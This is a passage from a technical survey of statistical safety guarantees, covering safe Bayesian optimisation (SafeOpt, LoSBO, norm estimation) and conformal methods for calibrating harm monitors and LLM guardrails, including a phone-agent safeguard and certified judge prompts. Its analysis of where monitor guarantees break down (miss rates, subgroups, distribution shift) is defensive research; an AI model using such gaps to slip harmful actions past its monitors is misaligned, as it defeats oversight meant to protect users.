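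The noise level $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise if the noise is Gaussian, and otherwise the standard deviation of a Gaussian with tails at least as heavy as the noise's. The log determinant measures how much measurements at the chosen settings could reveal about $f$. It grows with every measurement, but slowly when the settings are close together. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the noise, the bound then holds at every setting and after every measurement.

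This guarantee doesn't need exchangeability. It covers settings that look nothing like the measured ones, and the algorithm may choose where to measure next based on earlier results. It also has no risk level α, because every accepted setting is safe as long as the bound holds. However, the engineer has to supply $B$.

Suppose a setting has $\mu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, with $s = 0.1$, a log determinant of 10 and δ = 5%. The noise term is then $0.1\sqrt{10 + 5.99} \approx 0.4$, so $\beta = B + 0.4$.

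- If $B = 1$, the lower bound on $f(x)$ is $0.8 - 1.4 \times 0.2 = 0.52$, and the setting counts as safe.
- If $B = 5$, the lower bound is $0.8 - 5.4 \times 0.2 = -0.28$, and it does not.

The verdict changes at $B = 3.6$, even though the measurements stay the same. An engineer who treated the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of a correct Bayesian posterior would put the chance that this setting is unsafe at about 1 in 30,000, since zero lies four standard deviations below the mean.

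### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this bound to tune a system without ever trying an unsafe setting. Engineers have applied it and its variants to robot controllers and to deep brain stimulation. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the setting. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

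1. It fits the Gaussian process and computes a lower and an upper bound on $f$ at every setting, keeping the tightest bounds found so far.
2. It enlarges the safe set. A new setting $x'$ joins if some safe setting $x$ has a lower bound of at least $L\|x-x'\|$, because $f(x')$ then can't be negative.
3. Within the safe set, it finds the settings that might be the best one, and those where a good result could make further settings safe.
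4. Among these, it tries the setting with the widest gap between its bounds and adds the result to the data.

With $L = 2$, the example's lower bound of 0.52 would certify every setting within a distance of 0.26, but with $B = 5$ the same data would certify no new settings.

If the bound fails, SafeOpt may add an unsafe setting to the safe set and then try it on the real machine. The engineer also can't find a good β by trial and error, because even the first trial has to be safe.

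### What happens when engineers guess

As far as Fiedler and colleagues could establish, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the rigorous β with a heuristic, typically a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. One reason was that the older rigorous formulas gave margins so wide that the algorithm could not explore. In the example above, using β = 2 amounts to assuming that $B$ is 1.6.

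They first tested the guess on its own. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 data sets from each, with 100 noisy measurements per data set. With the correct kernel and β = 2, the function left the band $\mu \pm 2\sigma$ at one or more points in 27% of cases on average, though this rate varied widely between functions. According to the paper, the measurements came from only a quarter of the range over which the band had to hold. This makes the test demanding, but the rigorous bound is supposed to hold under these conditions too.

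They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions whose true norm was again 10. The last column shows how good the final setting was, where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible value. LoSBO is their alternative to SafeOpt.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
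| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, rigorous β with $B$ = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, rigorous β with $B$ = 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, rigorous β with $B$ = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With the true $B$, the formula's guarantee held. With a $B$ four times too small, more than 13% of the runs on one function were unsafe, although δ was 1%. The averages are much lower than this worst case, but a frequentist guarantee has to hold for each function, and the engineer doesn't know which one the machine has. Overestimating $B$ is also a problem, because two thirds of the runs couldn't start when it was set to twice its true value.

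Fiedler and colleagues go through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, such as an energy that penalises high frequencies, and find none that lets an engineer calculate $B$ beforehand from ordinary engineering knowledge. Finite data can't determine $B$ either. The engineer can compute the norm of the smoothest function through the measurements, but $f$ may have a narrow spike between two measured settings, and its norm can then be larger by any amount. Data can therefore only show that $B$ is at least some value, whereas safety requires an upper limit.

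### Limiting the slope instead

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, removes $B$ from the safety decision. It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known $E$ and that $f$ has a known Lipschitz constant $L$. After measuring $y$ at $x$, it adds to the safe set every $x'$ for which

$$y - E - L\|x - x'\| \ge 0.$$

The rule holds because $f(x)$ is at least $y - E$, and $f(x')$ is lower than $f(x)$ by at most $L\|x-x'\|$. With $y = 0.8$, $E = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, it certifies every setting within 0.35 of $x$. The guarantee is deterministic, so it needs no δ. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, but a bad β or a wrong kernel can only slow the search. One drawback is that SafeOpt's proof that it will eventually find the best setting it can safely reach no longer applies.

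This is the same kind of worst-case bound as in robust control, with the same strength and weakness. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can obtain a Lipschitz constant from physics or detailed simulations, and that practitioners must judge case by case whether to trust it. The constant limits a slope, which engineers can at least interpret and discuss. But *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, notes that finding an upper bound on it is not trivial in practice. A sample cannot establish such a bound, just as it cannot establish a worst-case error. In the experiments above, LoSBO received an $L$ computed from the true function on a fine grid and increased by 10%. The absence of unsafe trials therefore confirms the proof but does not show how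 well engineers can choose $L$.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, kept the norm and tried to estimate it. They generated thousands of random functions that agreed with the measurements up to noise, computed the norm of each, and took the average plus an allowance for sampling error. In a toy example with a true norm of 1, their bound was 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

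The theorem behind this method assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real function. This depends on how the engineer generates them, particularly on the largest bump allowed between measurements. The paper acknowledges that the assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the permitted bumps are too small. The data then look smooth even though the function is not, which is also when an overestimate of $B$ matters most.

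*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with the scenario approach. The method generates 1,000 random functions, discards some of those with the largest norms, and uses the largest norm that remains. In a test on 200 synthetic functions, the estimate was too low in two cases, or 1%, when up to 10% was permitted. The method also tuned controllers for six simulated machines and a real pendulum without an unsafe trial, while SafeOpt with a small guess for $B$ crashed a simulated lunar lander. At the error rates chosen for these experiments, the method formally guarantees that a whole run stays safe with a probability of about 89%.

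The theorem assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The synthetic test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, so the assumption is much more plausible for them than for a machine. Tokmak and colleagues concede that generating the random functions imposes a prior on $f$, and that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. The engineer must therefore trust a random generator instead of guessing $B$.

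They also estimate a separate norm for each small region around the measurements, since a function may be smooth where it is safe and rough elsewhere. Their example is a system that multiplies its state by $a$ at each step. It settles if $a = 0.9999$ and diverges if $a = 1.0001$, so its performance drops sharply at the edge of the safe range. A region that includes such an edge needs a large norm, but measurements taken only on the safe side may not reveal this.

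*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the most rigorous estimate so far of the norm of $f$. The method measures $f$ on finer and finer grids and tracks the norm of the smoothest function through the points. If $f$ is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory gives the form of the curve along which this norm approaches that of $f$, so the curve can be fitted and extrapolated. On functions with known norms, the estimates were typically within a fraction of a percent of the true value. A second version aims for an upper bound. The paper reports that this version never fell below the true norm, but its results include one estimate slightly below it, 4.49873 against 4.49880.

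The method needs noise-free measurements that can be taken safely anywhere on a dense grid. An engineer who wants to replace a slow control program with a fast approximation can get these by running the slow program offline. In a simulated chemical reactor, the resulting error bound held at all 10,000 points checked. A robot that must not hit the wall while learning can't safely take measurements everywhere on the grid. The extrapolation is also partly heuristic, as Wenzel and colleagues say, because the theory describes the limit of ever finer grids.

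### The wrong kernel

A norm bound $B$ is meaningful only for a specific kernel. Among the functions that Wenzel and colleagues tested, $\sin(2\pi x)$ has a norm of 4.5, 21.2 or 64.7 under three standard kernels of increasing smoothness. Another function has a norm of 1.53 under the roughest kernel but an infinite norm under the other two, so no choice of $B$ would make the Gaussian process bound valid for that function with those two kernels.

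A wrong length scale can also lead to unsafe trials. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with the rigorous β but a length scale four times too long, and it made unsafe trials. The paper reports them in 12.6% of all runs but in only 9.4% of runs on the worst function. Both figures can't be right, because the overall rate can't exceed the rate on the worst function, so the true frequency is unclear. Engineers often adjust the length scale as they collect data, which the guarantee does not cover.

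Some bounds allow for a slightly wrong kernel. Suppose $f$ never differs by more than ε from some function in the kernel's space with norm at most $B$. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) then adds a term $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/\lambda}$ to the confidence width, where $N$ is the number of measurements in the region. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the term is 0.1 after 100 measurements and 1 after 10,000. It grows because the misfit is systematic and doesn't average out as noise does. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) states a similar result, which requires valid upper limits on the norm, the noise and the misfit, so the engineer must justify the value of ε as well.

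Most other recent progress concerns noise. In *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) derive the tightest possible bound when the engineer knows only a limit on the sum of the squared noise values. The noise may be biased or correlated. The bound gives much smaller margins than a standard probabilistic bound when there are few measurements, but the margins stop improving when there are many, because noise that isn't assumed independent can't be relied on to average out.

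In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) split the margin into one part for the uncertainty that would remain even if the measurements were noise-free and another for the noise itself. The result covers correlated and heavy-tailed noise. They tested it in a simulated controller that subtracts the margin from a predicted safety value, much as a barrier filter subtracts $c$. Once the controller had enough data, it found a permitted action in more states than it did with two earlier bounds.

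Both papers assume the right kernel and a known $B$. Lahr and colleagues add that engineers typically set both empirically, using cross-validation and estimating the norm from data. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assume that the norm or a bound on it is known. The latter points out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some structural assumption. In the worked example, better treatment of noise could reduce β by at most 0.4, while the choice between $B = 1$ and $B = 5$ changes it by 4.

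### Smoothness in text and activations

To use such a bound for a request classifier, a developer would let $f(x)$ be how safe it is to answer request $x$, and would need a measure of distance under which $f$ is smooth. For a robot, differences in position and speed often work, at least away from sharp edges like the one at $a = 1$. For text, differences in spelling don't work. Removing "not" from "Which cleaning products should I not mix?" changes only three letters but may reverse what the user wants, while translating the question into Finnish changes nearly every letter but keeps the meaning. Distances between a model's internal activations may track meaning better, but the model was trained to predict text, and nothing in that training makes safety vary smoothly across the activations.

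The guarantee concerns the true harm, so evidence for the Lipschitz constant $L$ again has to come from labels, even though a developer can in principle calculate how fast a monitor's score changes with its input. Labelled requests can show that a proposed $L$ is too small. Let $f$ be 1 for harmless requests and 0 for harmful ones, with 0.5 as the limit. If a harmless and a harmful request lie 0.01 apart, then $L$ is at least 100, and a request labelled harmless certifies only those within 0.005 of it. Even if the developer finds no such pair among a few thousand labelled requests, there may be many among the unlabelled ones.

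High dimensionality is a further obstacle, since activations typically have thousands of coordinates. SafeOpt's grid becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. Tokmak and colleagues reached eight dimensions by working in small regions. The 2026 norm estimate requires a dense grid, which would need 100 million points for eight coordinates at ten points each.

The work closest to neural networks is *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026), which extends kernel error bounds to models that depend nonlinearly on their parameters. It assumes that some model of the chosen form generated the data, and there is no obvious reason to believe that this is true for harm. The experiments with SafeOpt, LoSBO and the estimates of $B$ used synthetic functions, simulated machines and a real pendulum. None tested whether harm varies smoothly with text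 or activations, so a developer cannot use them to choose $B$ or $L$ for a language model.

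## How does conformal prediction choose a threshold?

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold from calibration data, a set of labelled harmful cases that must be exchangeable with future harmful cases. It doesn't assume that harm varies smoothly with text, or even that the monitor's scores are informative. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s so that a classifier could give a set of plausible labels instead of a single guess. For a safeguard, only the label "harmful" matters, and the safeguard intervenes unless the calibration data make that label implausible for the current case.

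### The rank argument

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration set separate from the training data. Suppose an engineer has recorded $n$ errors of a robot's model on runs not used for training. If the next error is exchangeable with these and no two tie, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ errors, so it is among the $m$ smallest with probability $m/(n+1)$. The engineer sets the margin at the $m$-th smallest recorded error, with $m = \lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, so the next error exceeds it with probability at most $\alpha$. With 199 errors and $\alpha$ = 1%, the margin is the second-largest error.

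For a request classifier, the dangerous errors are low scores on harmful requests, so the developer counts from the bottom. Take $n$ harmful requests and set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest of their scores. The safeguard misses a new harmful request if it scores below that, which means taking one of the lowest $k$ places:

$$\Pr(\text{new harmful request gets through}) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The largest $k$ that keeps this probability within the risk level is $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$. Ties can only lower the probability.

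If $\alpha(n+1)$ is less than 1, then $k = 0$ and even the lowest calibration score is too high a threshold, so the only way to meet the guarantee is to block everything. A usable threshold therefore requires $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$, or at least 99 harmful requests for a risk level of 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

This calculation uses only harmful requests. Vovk (2012) explains in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that calibrating within one label lets the designer control the miss rate, whereas mixing the labels lets the designer control only an overall error rate. The guarantee also holds if harmful requests become more or less common, as long as they still come from the same distribution. The calibration and deployment cases have to match, but, as Bates and colleagues point out, the monitor's training data can come from anywhere.

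### The 500 requests again

The developer from the earlier example has 500 harmful requests and a risk level of 1%. Since $\alpha(n+1) = 5.01$, the threshold for the marginal guarantee is the fifth-smallest score. Four calibration requests score below it, and the average miss rate is 5/501, just under 1%. The obvious threshold, the sixth-smallest score, lets through five of the 500 and has an average miss rate of 1.2%. The margin is the gap between the fifth- and sixth-smallest scores, which may be tiny.

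The developer has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives can have a higher miss rate than the average over all such sets. The true miss rate exceeds α when fewer than $k$ of the calibration requests come from the lowest-scoring share α of all harmful requests. For independent draws and continuous scores, Vovk's condition for keeping the miss rate at or below α with confidence 1 − δ is therefore that the binomial probability of fewer than $k$ such requests is at most δ. This is the scenario formula from robust control, with $k$ in place of the number of parameters. The table applies it to the 500 requests. The last column gives the level that the true miss rate exceeds for only one calibration set in twenty.

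| Threshold | Calibration requests let through | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true rate is above 1% | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-smallest score | 5 | 1.2% | 62% | 2.1% |
| Fifth-smallest | 4 | 1.0% | 44% | 1.8% |
| Fourth-smallest | 3 | 0.8% | 26% | 1.5% |
| Third-smallest | 2 | 0.6% | 12% | 1.3% |
| Second-smallest | 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Smallest | 0 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

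With the marginal rule, the developer has a 44% chance of deploying a safeguard that misses more than 1%, and with an unlucky sample the true miss rate can be around 1.8%. If δ is 5%, the threshold has to drop from the sixth-smallest score to the second-smallest, and the margin is the gap between them. The developer can measure how many false alarms this margin adds by testing on harmless requests, which are usually easy to collect.

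More data narrows the difference between the two guarantees. With 5,000 harmful requests, the marginal rule sets the threshold at the 50th-smallest score and the high-confidence rule sets it at the 39th.

### Testing a threshold that is already fixed

Sometimes the threshold comes from elsewhere, such as a vendor's default setting, and the developer only wants to know how often it misses harmful cases. If it misses $m$ of $n$ fresh harmful cases, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the largest miss rate at which $m$ or fewer misses would have a probability of at least δ. With no misses, the bound equals $1 - \delta^{1/n}$. The last column of the table shows bounds calculated this way.

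Bates and colleagues recommend this exact binomial bound whenever each case is simply a hit or a miss. The choice of bound matters at low risk levels. Hoeffding's inequality, a popular alternative, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured rate, which is 5.5 percentage points for 500 requests. With that margin, we could not certify a 1% miss rate even if the safeguard caught all 500. We would need about 15,000 requests without a miss, compared with 299 for the exact bound.

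The same data can be used to choose a threshold and bound its miss rate, if this is done correctly. Bates and colleagues call the result a risk-controlling prediction set. Their procedure computes an upper bound on the miss rate at every threshold and picks the highest threshold for which the bounds at that threshold and every lower one are below α. Checking many bounds normally raises the chance that one of them is wrong. Here, however, lowering the threshold can never raise the miss rate, so the procedure can choose a threshold whose true miss rate is above α only if the bound is wrong at the threshold where the true rate is exactly α. This has a probability of at most δ.

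### When some misses are worse than others

An AI agent may take several harmful actions in one session, and a monitor may catch some of them. The loss for that session could be the share of harmful actions that got through, which is a number between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the rank argument to such losses. Let $L_i(t)$ be the loss on case $i$ at threshold $t$, and $B$ the largest possible loss. The method picks the highest threshold for which

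$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra $B$ is the largest possible loss, used in place of the new case's unknown loss. If the true losses of all $n+1$ cases average at most α at the chosen threshold, exchangeability keeps the expected loss on the new case at or below α too. Replacing the unknown loss with $B$ only makes the choice more cautious. When losses are 0 or 1, the rule allows four misses among the 500 requests, so it again returns the fifth-smallest score.

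The guarantee covers only the expected loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of the polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A model could also average 10% by missing one polyp in ten entirely and marking the rest perfectly.

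The loss must never increase as the safeguard becomes more cautious. A miss rate satisfies this condition, but a loss that adds up missed attacks and needless refusals does not, because lowering the threshold reduces the first and increases the second. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that violate this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum $B$, whatever α the designer chose. One fix is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at any lower threshold. This is valid but of little use when blocking everything produces a very large loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses outside the original condition. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) uses e-values to improve on existing rules, including the standard one, but the result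 is still a bound on the expected loss.

### Comparing many designs

Developers usually try several monitors, built with different models, prompts and training sets, and may be tempted to test them all on the same calibration set and keep the best.

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate monitors and sets each one's threshold at its second-smallest score on the 500 requests. Each threshold has a 4% chance of giving a true miss rate above 1%. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one candidate exceeds 1% would be 56%. Monitors tested on the same requests tend to err together, which lowers this figure. However, the developer will probably deploy the candidate with the fewest false alarms, and a threshold that is too high also produces few false alarms. Choosing this way therefore favours monitors whose thresholds were set too high by chance, which raises the risk that the deployed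 monitor exceeds 1%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) takes each candidate setting and tests the hypothesis that its risk is above α, certifying the setting if the test rejects that hypothesis. For a miss rate, the p-value is the probability of seeing as few misses as were observed, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly α. The method limits the probability of any false certification to δ. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of $N$ candidates at level $\delta/N$. The developer can then choose any certified setting, even using the same data, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

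This protection makes certification harder when data are scarce. For 20 candidates, each test has to meet a level of 0.25%. A monitor that catches all 500 calibration requests has a p-value of 0.66%, so the developer can't certify any of the 20 at a miss rate of 1%. Even a monitor that catches every request would need 597 of them. With 500, the developer can certify a candidate only if it catches every request and is one of at most seven tested.

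The developer can avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance and stopping at the first failure. For a single monitor, the natural order runs from the lowest threshold upwards. In the running example, the p-values are 0.7%, 4.0% and 12%, so the procedure stops at the third test and keeps the second-smallest score, as before. For several monitors, the developer must choose the order without looking at the calibration results. Alternatively, the developer can compare the candidates on 201 of the requests and test the best one on the other 299. That is just enough requests to certify a 1% miss rate if the threshold is the lowest score.

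*Learn then Test* is most useful for safeguards with several settings. A two-stage classifier has one threshold for passing a request to the second stage and another for refusing it, so its settings can't be ordered on a single scale from cautious to permissive. The method can also test a limit on misses and a limit on false alarms together. If no setting passes both tests, it returns none. Like the method of Bates and colleagues, it assumes that the data are drawn independently from one distribution.

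### A warning system from 30 examples

Conformal prediction is useful in robotics because it needs few examples, and dangerous situations are hard to collect. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether 30 examples of danger are enough to tune a warning system to a miss rate of 5%. Their main test was a driver alert system that uses an existing program to predict how nearby vehicles will move, and warns the driver if the predicted distance to another vehicle falls below a threshold. They calibrated the threshold only on situations in which a vehicle did come too close.

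With 50 to 70 such situations from one driving dataset and about 50 from another, the average miss rate over 100 random splits stayed within the theoretical bound. The false alarm rate on the first dataset was well below 1%. In a second test, the system had to warn when a robot arm was about to fail to pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful picks. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% of the failures, and the false alarm rate fell to 4%.

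Luo and colleagues then replaced the robot's score with random numbers. The miss rate still met its target, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of the successful picks. The guarantee holds however bad the monitor is, so only the false alarms reveal a bad monitor.

For 30 examples and α = 5%, the rule gives $k = \lfloor 1.55 \rfloor = 1$, so the threshold is the lowest danger score among the 30. A new dangerous situation scores below all of them with probability 1/31, or 3.2%, which meets the target. But if a system catches 30 out of 30 in a separate test, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues say that such a result can't prove a miss rate below 5%.

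Both statements are correct, because the 3.2% is only a marginal guarantee, which covers the average over possible sets of examples. If the examples are drawn independently, 21% of sets of 30 produce a warning system that misses more than 5% of dangerous situations. Luo and colleagues argue that the average is what matters to an individual driver, who will rarely meet more than one such situation. They concede that it may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because failures can be correlated.

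The paper reports that the miss rate varied little between splits and takes this as evidence that failures don't cluster in practice. At a target of 6%, the variance was 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. Sampling error in sets of about 50 could easily explain this much variation, so it is no sign of clustering, but it also doesn't show that any one system's miss rate is close to 6%.

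The paper also overstates how many examples a stronger, high-confidence guarantee needs. Its estimate is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality and comes to about 600 at α = 5%. The exact binomial calculation gives a minimum of 59, compared with 19 for the marginal guarantee. Engineers who can find 30 dangerous situations may well be able to find 59.

### A robot among people

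Conformal risk control can also set the margin of a barrier filter. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated robot that must pass people without knowing where they will walk. The filter predicts the barrier condition from a model of human behaviour and subtracts a margin λ. The loss is the amount by which the prediction error exceeds λ, or zero if the margin covers it. The method chooses the smallest λ that keeps the expected loss within α. Successive moments of an encounter aren't exchangeable, so the method uses a variant from *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) that gives recent data more weight and adds a term for the remaining mismatch.

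An excess can be small on average and still be likely. Gonzales and colleagues bound the probability of an excess with Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity with mean α exceeds $a$ with probability at most $\alpha/a$. To keep the failure probability at $p$, the filter must therefore add $a = \alpha/p$ to its margin, ignoring the mismatch term. They set α = 0.01 and expect roughly 99% safety per step. By their theorem, that would require an extra margin of 0.01/0.01 = 1, but the paper's algorithm subtracts only λ. Their barrier function is the squared distance to the person in metres, minus 1. For a robot keeping a constant distance, the extra term alone would raise the minimum distance from 1 metre to 1.4.

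The table compares three filters. The fixed margin is a single λ for the whole encounter, while a small neural network predicts the adaptive margin's λ at each step. A model trained on recordings of real pedestrians generated the crowd's movements.

| Margin | Collisions, one person | Reached the goal, one person | Collisions, crowd | Reached the goal, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
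| Fixed | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adaptive | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin is clearly the best compromise here, but it is not certified, since the robot still violated the safety constraint at a rate of 15% with one person and 53.2% in the crowd. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot misses the 99% target and blame errors in the network that predicts the margin. The rank argument covers a margin computed from the calibration data, not a network's prediction of it. The researchers also expect the method to perform worse if people behave differently from the training data.

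### Individual requests and subgroups

All these guarantees are averages over cases. Without further assumptions, only a useless safeguard can guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% on each particular request.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this in their textbook by changing the population slightly. Suppose a safeguard gives the 1% guarantee for every request in every possible population, and some harmless request is so rare that it will practically never recur. Suppose also that a second population is the same except that, one time in a billion, this exact request arrives and is harmful. There, the request is nearly always harmful when it appears, so the safeguard must block it with a probability of about 99%. But 500 calibration cases from the second population differ from 500 cases from the first with a probability of at most one in two million, so the safeguard must also block the request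 about 99% of the time in the first population. The same holds for every other rare request, so the safeguard blocks nearly everything.

Vovk proved a version of this result for classification and for numerical predictions. In the numerical case, the prediction intervals become infinitely long. Asking instead for the probability that a particular request is harmful doesn't avoid the problem. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for conditional means, and the conditional mean of a yes-or-no label is that probability. A Gaussian process bound does apply to each input, but only because its user assumes that nearby inputs behave alike.

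A weaker requirement is a guarantee for every possible subgroup above a given size, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) considered in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A crude way to get this is to tighten the marginal guarantee. If the overall miss rate is at most 0.05%, then a group that makes up 5% of harmful requests has a miss rate of at most 1%, even if all the misses fall on that group. This marginal guarantee requires at least 1,999 harmful requests and a much lower threshold. For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method does essentially better than this crude approach in terms of interval width.

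A developer who names the groups in advance can calibrate a separate threshold for each, and the rank argument then holds within every group. If the safeguard can't tell which group a request belongs to, it can apply the lowest threshold to every request, which preserves the guarantee for all groups but causes more false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* describes a different kind of protection, which corrects a model so that its average prediction is close to the average outcome in each group. The permitted error shrinks as the calibration set grows, but it is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population.

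Setting a separate threshold for each group is still difficult when groups are small. If 500 harmful requests are split evenly among five languages, each language has 100. That is just above the 99 needed to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% on average, but below the 299 needed to guarantee it with 95% confidence. If a language has only 25 of the 500 requests, setting its threshold at the lowest of their scores guarantees a miss rate of at most about 3.8% on average, or about 11% with 95% confidence. To guarantee 1% for that language, a developer would have to block every request in it.

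## How are thresholds set for AI guardrails today?

Runtime safeguards around language models are usually called "guardrails". Some researchers now choose the rate of harm they will tolerate, then use conformal methods to calibrate the guardrail to it. Anthropic and Google have described setting thresholds for guardrails in production based mainly on how many false alarms and how much computation they can accept.

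### When a phone agent may act alone

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard for AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. One wrong tap can send money or share a private photo. A monitor scores the risk of each action on the current screen before the agent takes it. If the score is low enough, the agent acts alone. Otherwise, a second model examines the action and recommends that the agent abort, reconsider or ask the user to confirm.

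The threshold comes from conformal risk control. An action has a loss of 1 if it is harmful and the agent carries it out without asking, and 0 otherwise. With 1,075 labelled actions in the calibration set and α = 5%, the threshold may let through at most 52 harmful ones.

The guarantee therefore limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out, on average over calibration sets. This differs from the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that are carried out. If 4% of an agent's proposals were harmful, the agent could carry out all of them and stay within a 5% limit.

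The difference is large in the paper's own results. In a test on 1,075 actions with a 5% limit, 2.42% of the actions were harmful and went ahead, well within the limit. The monitor stopped another 10.05%. Even if every action it stopped was harmful, it missed 26 of 134 harmful actions, or 19%. If some of the stopped actions were harmless, the miss rate was higher.

In another comparison at the same threshold, 5.67% of actions were harmful and went ahead, slightly more than the limit. Sampling error could explain this, since 61 harmful actions out of 1,075 is about one standard deviation above the 54 expected at a true rate of 5%. The agent also carried out more of its actions in this comparison, possibly because the second model released some that the monitor had stopped. The guarantee does not cover harm from such releases, because only the monitor's threshold was calibrated.

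Feng and colleagues also tested the system on Phone-Harm, a set of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks that people wrote independently of the calibration data. The guarantee doesn't extend to these tasks, because they can't be assumed to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. On the harmful tasks, 4.37% of the safeguarded agent's actions were harmful and went ahead. AutoGLM, an agent without the safeguard, had a lower rate of 3.58%, but it carried out only 44% of its actions, compared with 80% for the safeguarded agent.

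### Certifying a prompt

Some guardrails have no threshold to lower because they produce no usable score. For example, a developer can ask a general-purpose language model to answer "block" or "allow" for each request, and many commercial models give no usable score with the answer. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, control such a guardrail through its system prompt, the standing instructions for what to block. Among the prompts that meet a limit α on the miss rate, they look for the one with the fewest false alarms. Their guarantee is high-confidence, with δ set to 10%. The margin is the gap between a prompt's measured miss rate and α.

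Their simpler procedure, CPS, starts with a fixed pool of 20 candidate prompts, which an existing optimisation program writes using only training data. The researchers run every candidate on a separate calibration set and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its miss rate. Because they test 20 candidates, they apply the Bonferroni correction and allow each bound an error probability of 0.5%. Among the prompts whose bound is at most α, they choose the one that lets through the largest number of harmless cases.

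The size of the calibration set largely determines the margin. In one dataset with 903 calibration attacks, a prompt may miss up to 67 (7.4%) and still be certified at α = 10%. In another with 149, it may miss at most five (3.4%).

If no prompt in the pool passes, a developer will want to write better ones and try again. But if the results on the calibration set guide the rewriting, the prompts gradually adapt to that set, and their measured miss rates become too optimistic. The adaptive procedure, CRISP, allows this feedback but rations it. In each of up to 20 rounds, a language model rewrites one certified prompt to reduce its false alarms and one uncertified prompt to reduce its misses. The examples it works from come only from the training data. A method called Guess-and-Check controls what the search can find out about the calibration attacks:

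1. It computes an upper bound on the new prompt's miss rate from the training attacks. If this exceeds α, it rejects the prompt without consulting the calibration set.
2. Otherwise, it computes a bound from the calibration attacks. If the training bound is higher, it reports the training bound, which reveals only that the check succeeded.
3. If the training bound is not higher, it reports a rounded version of the miss rate on the calibration set, plus an allowance for error, and records a failed check.

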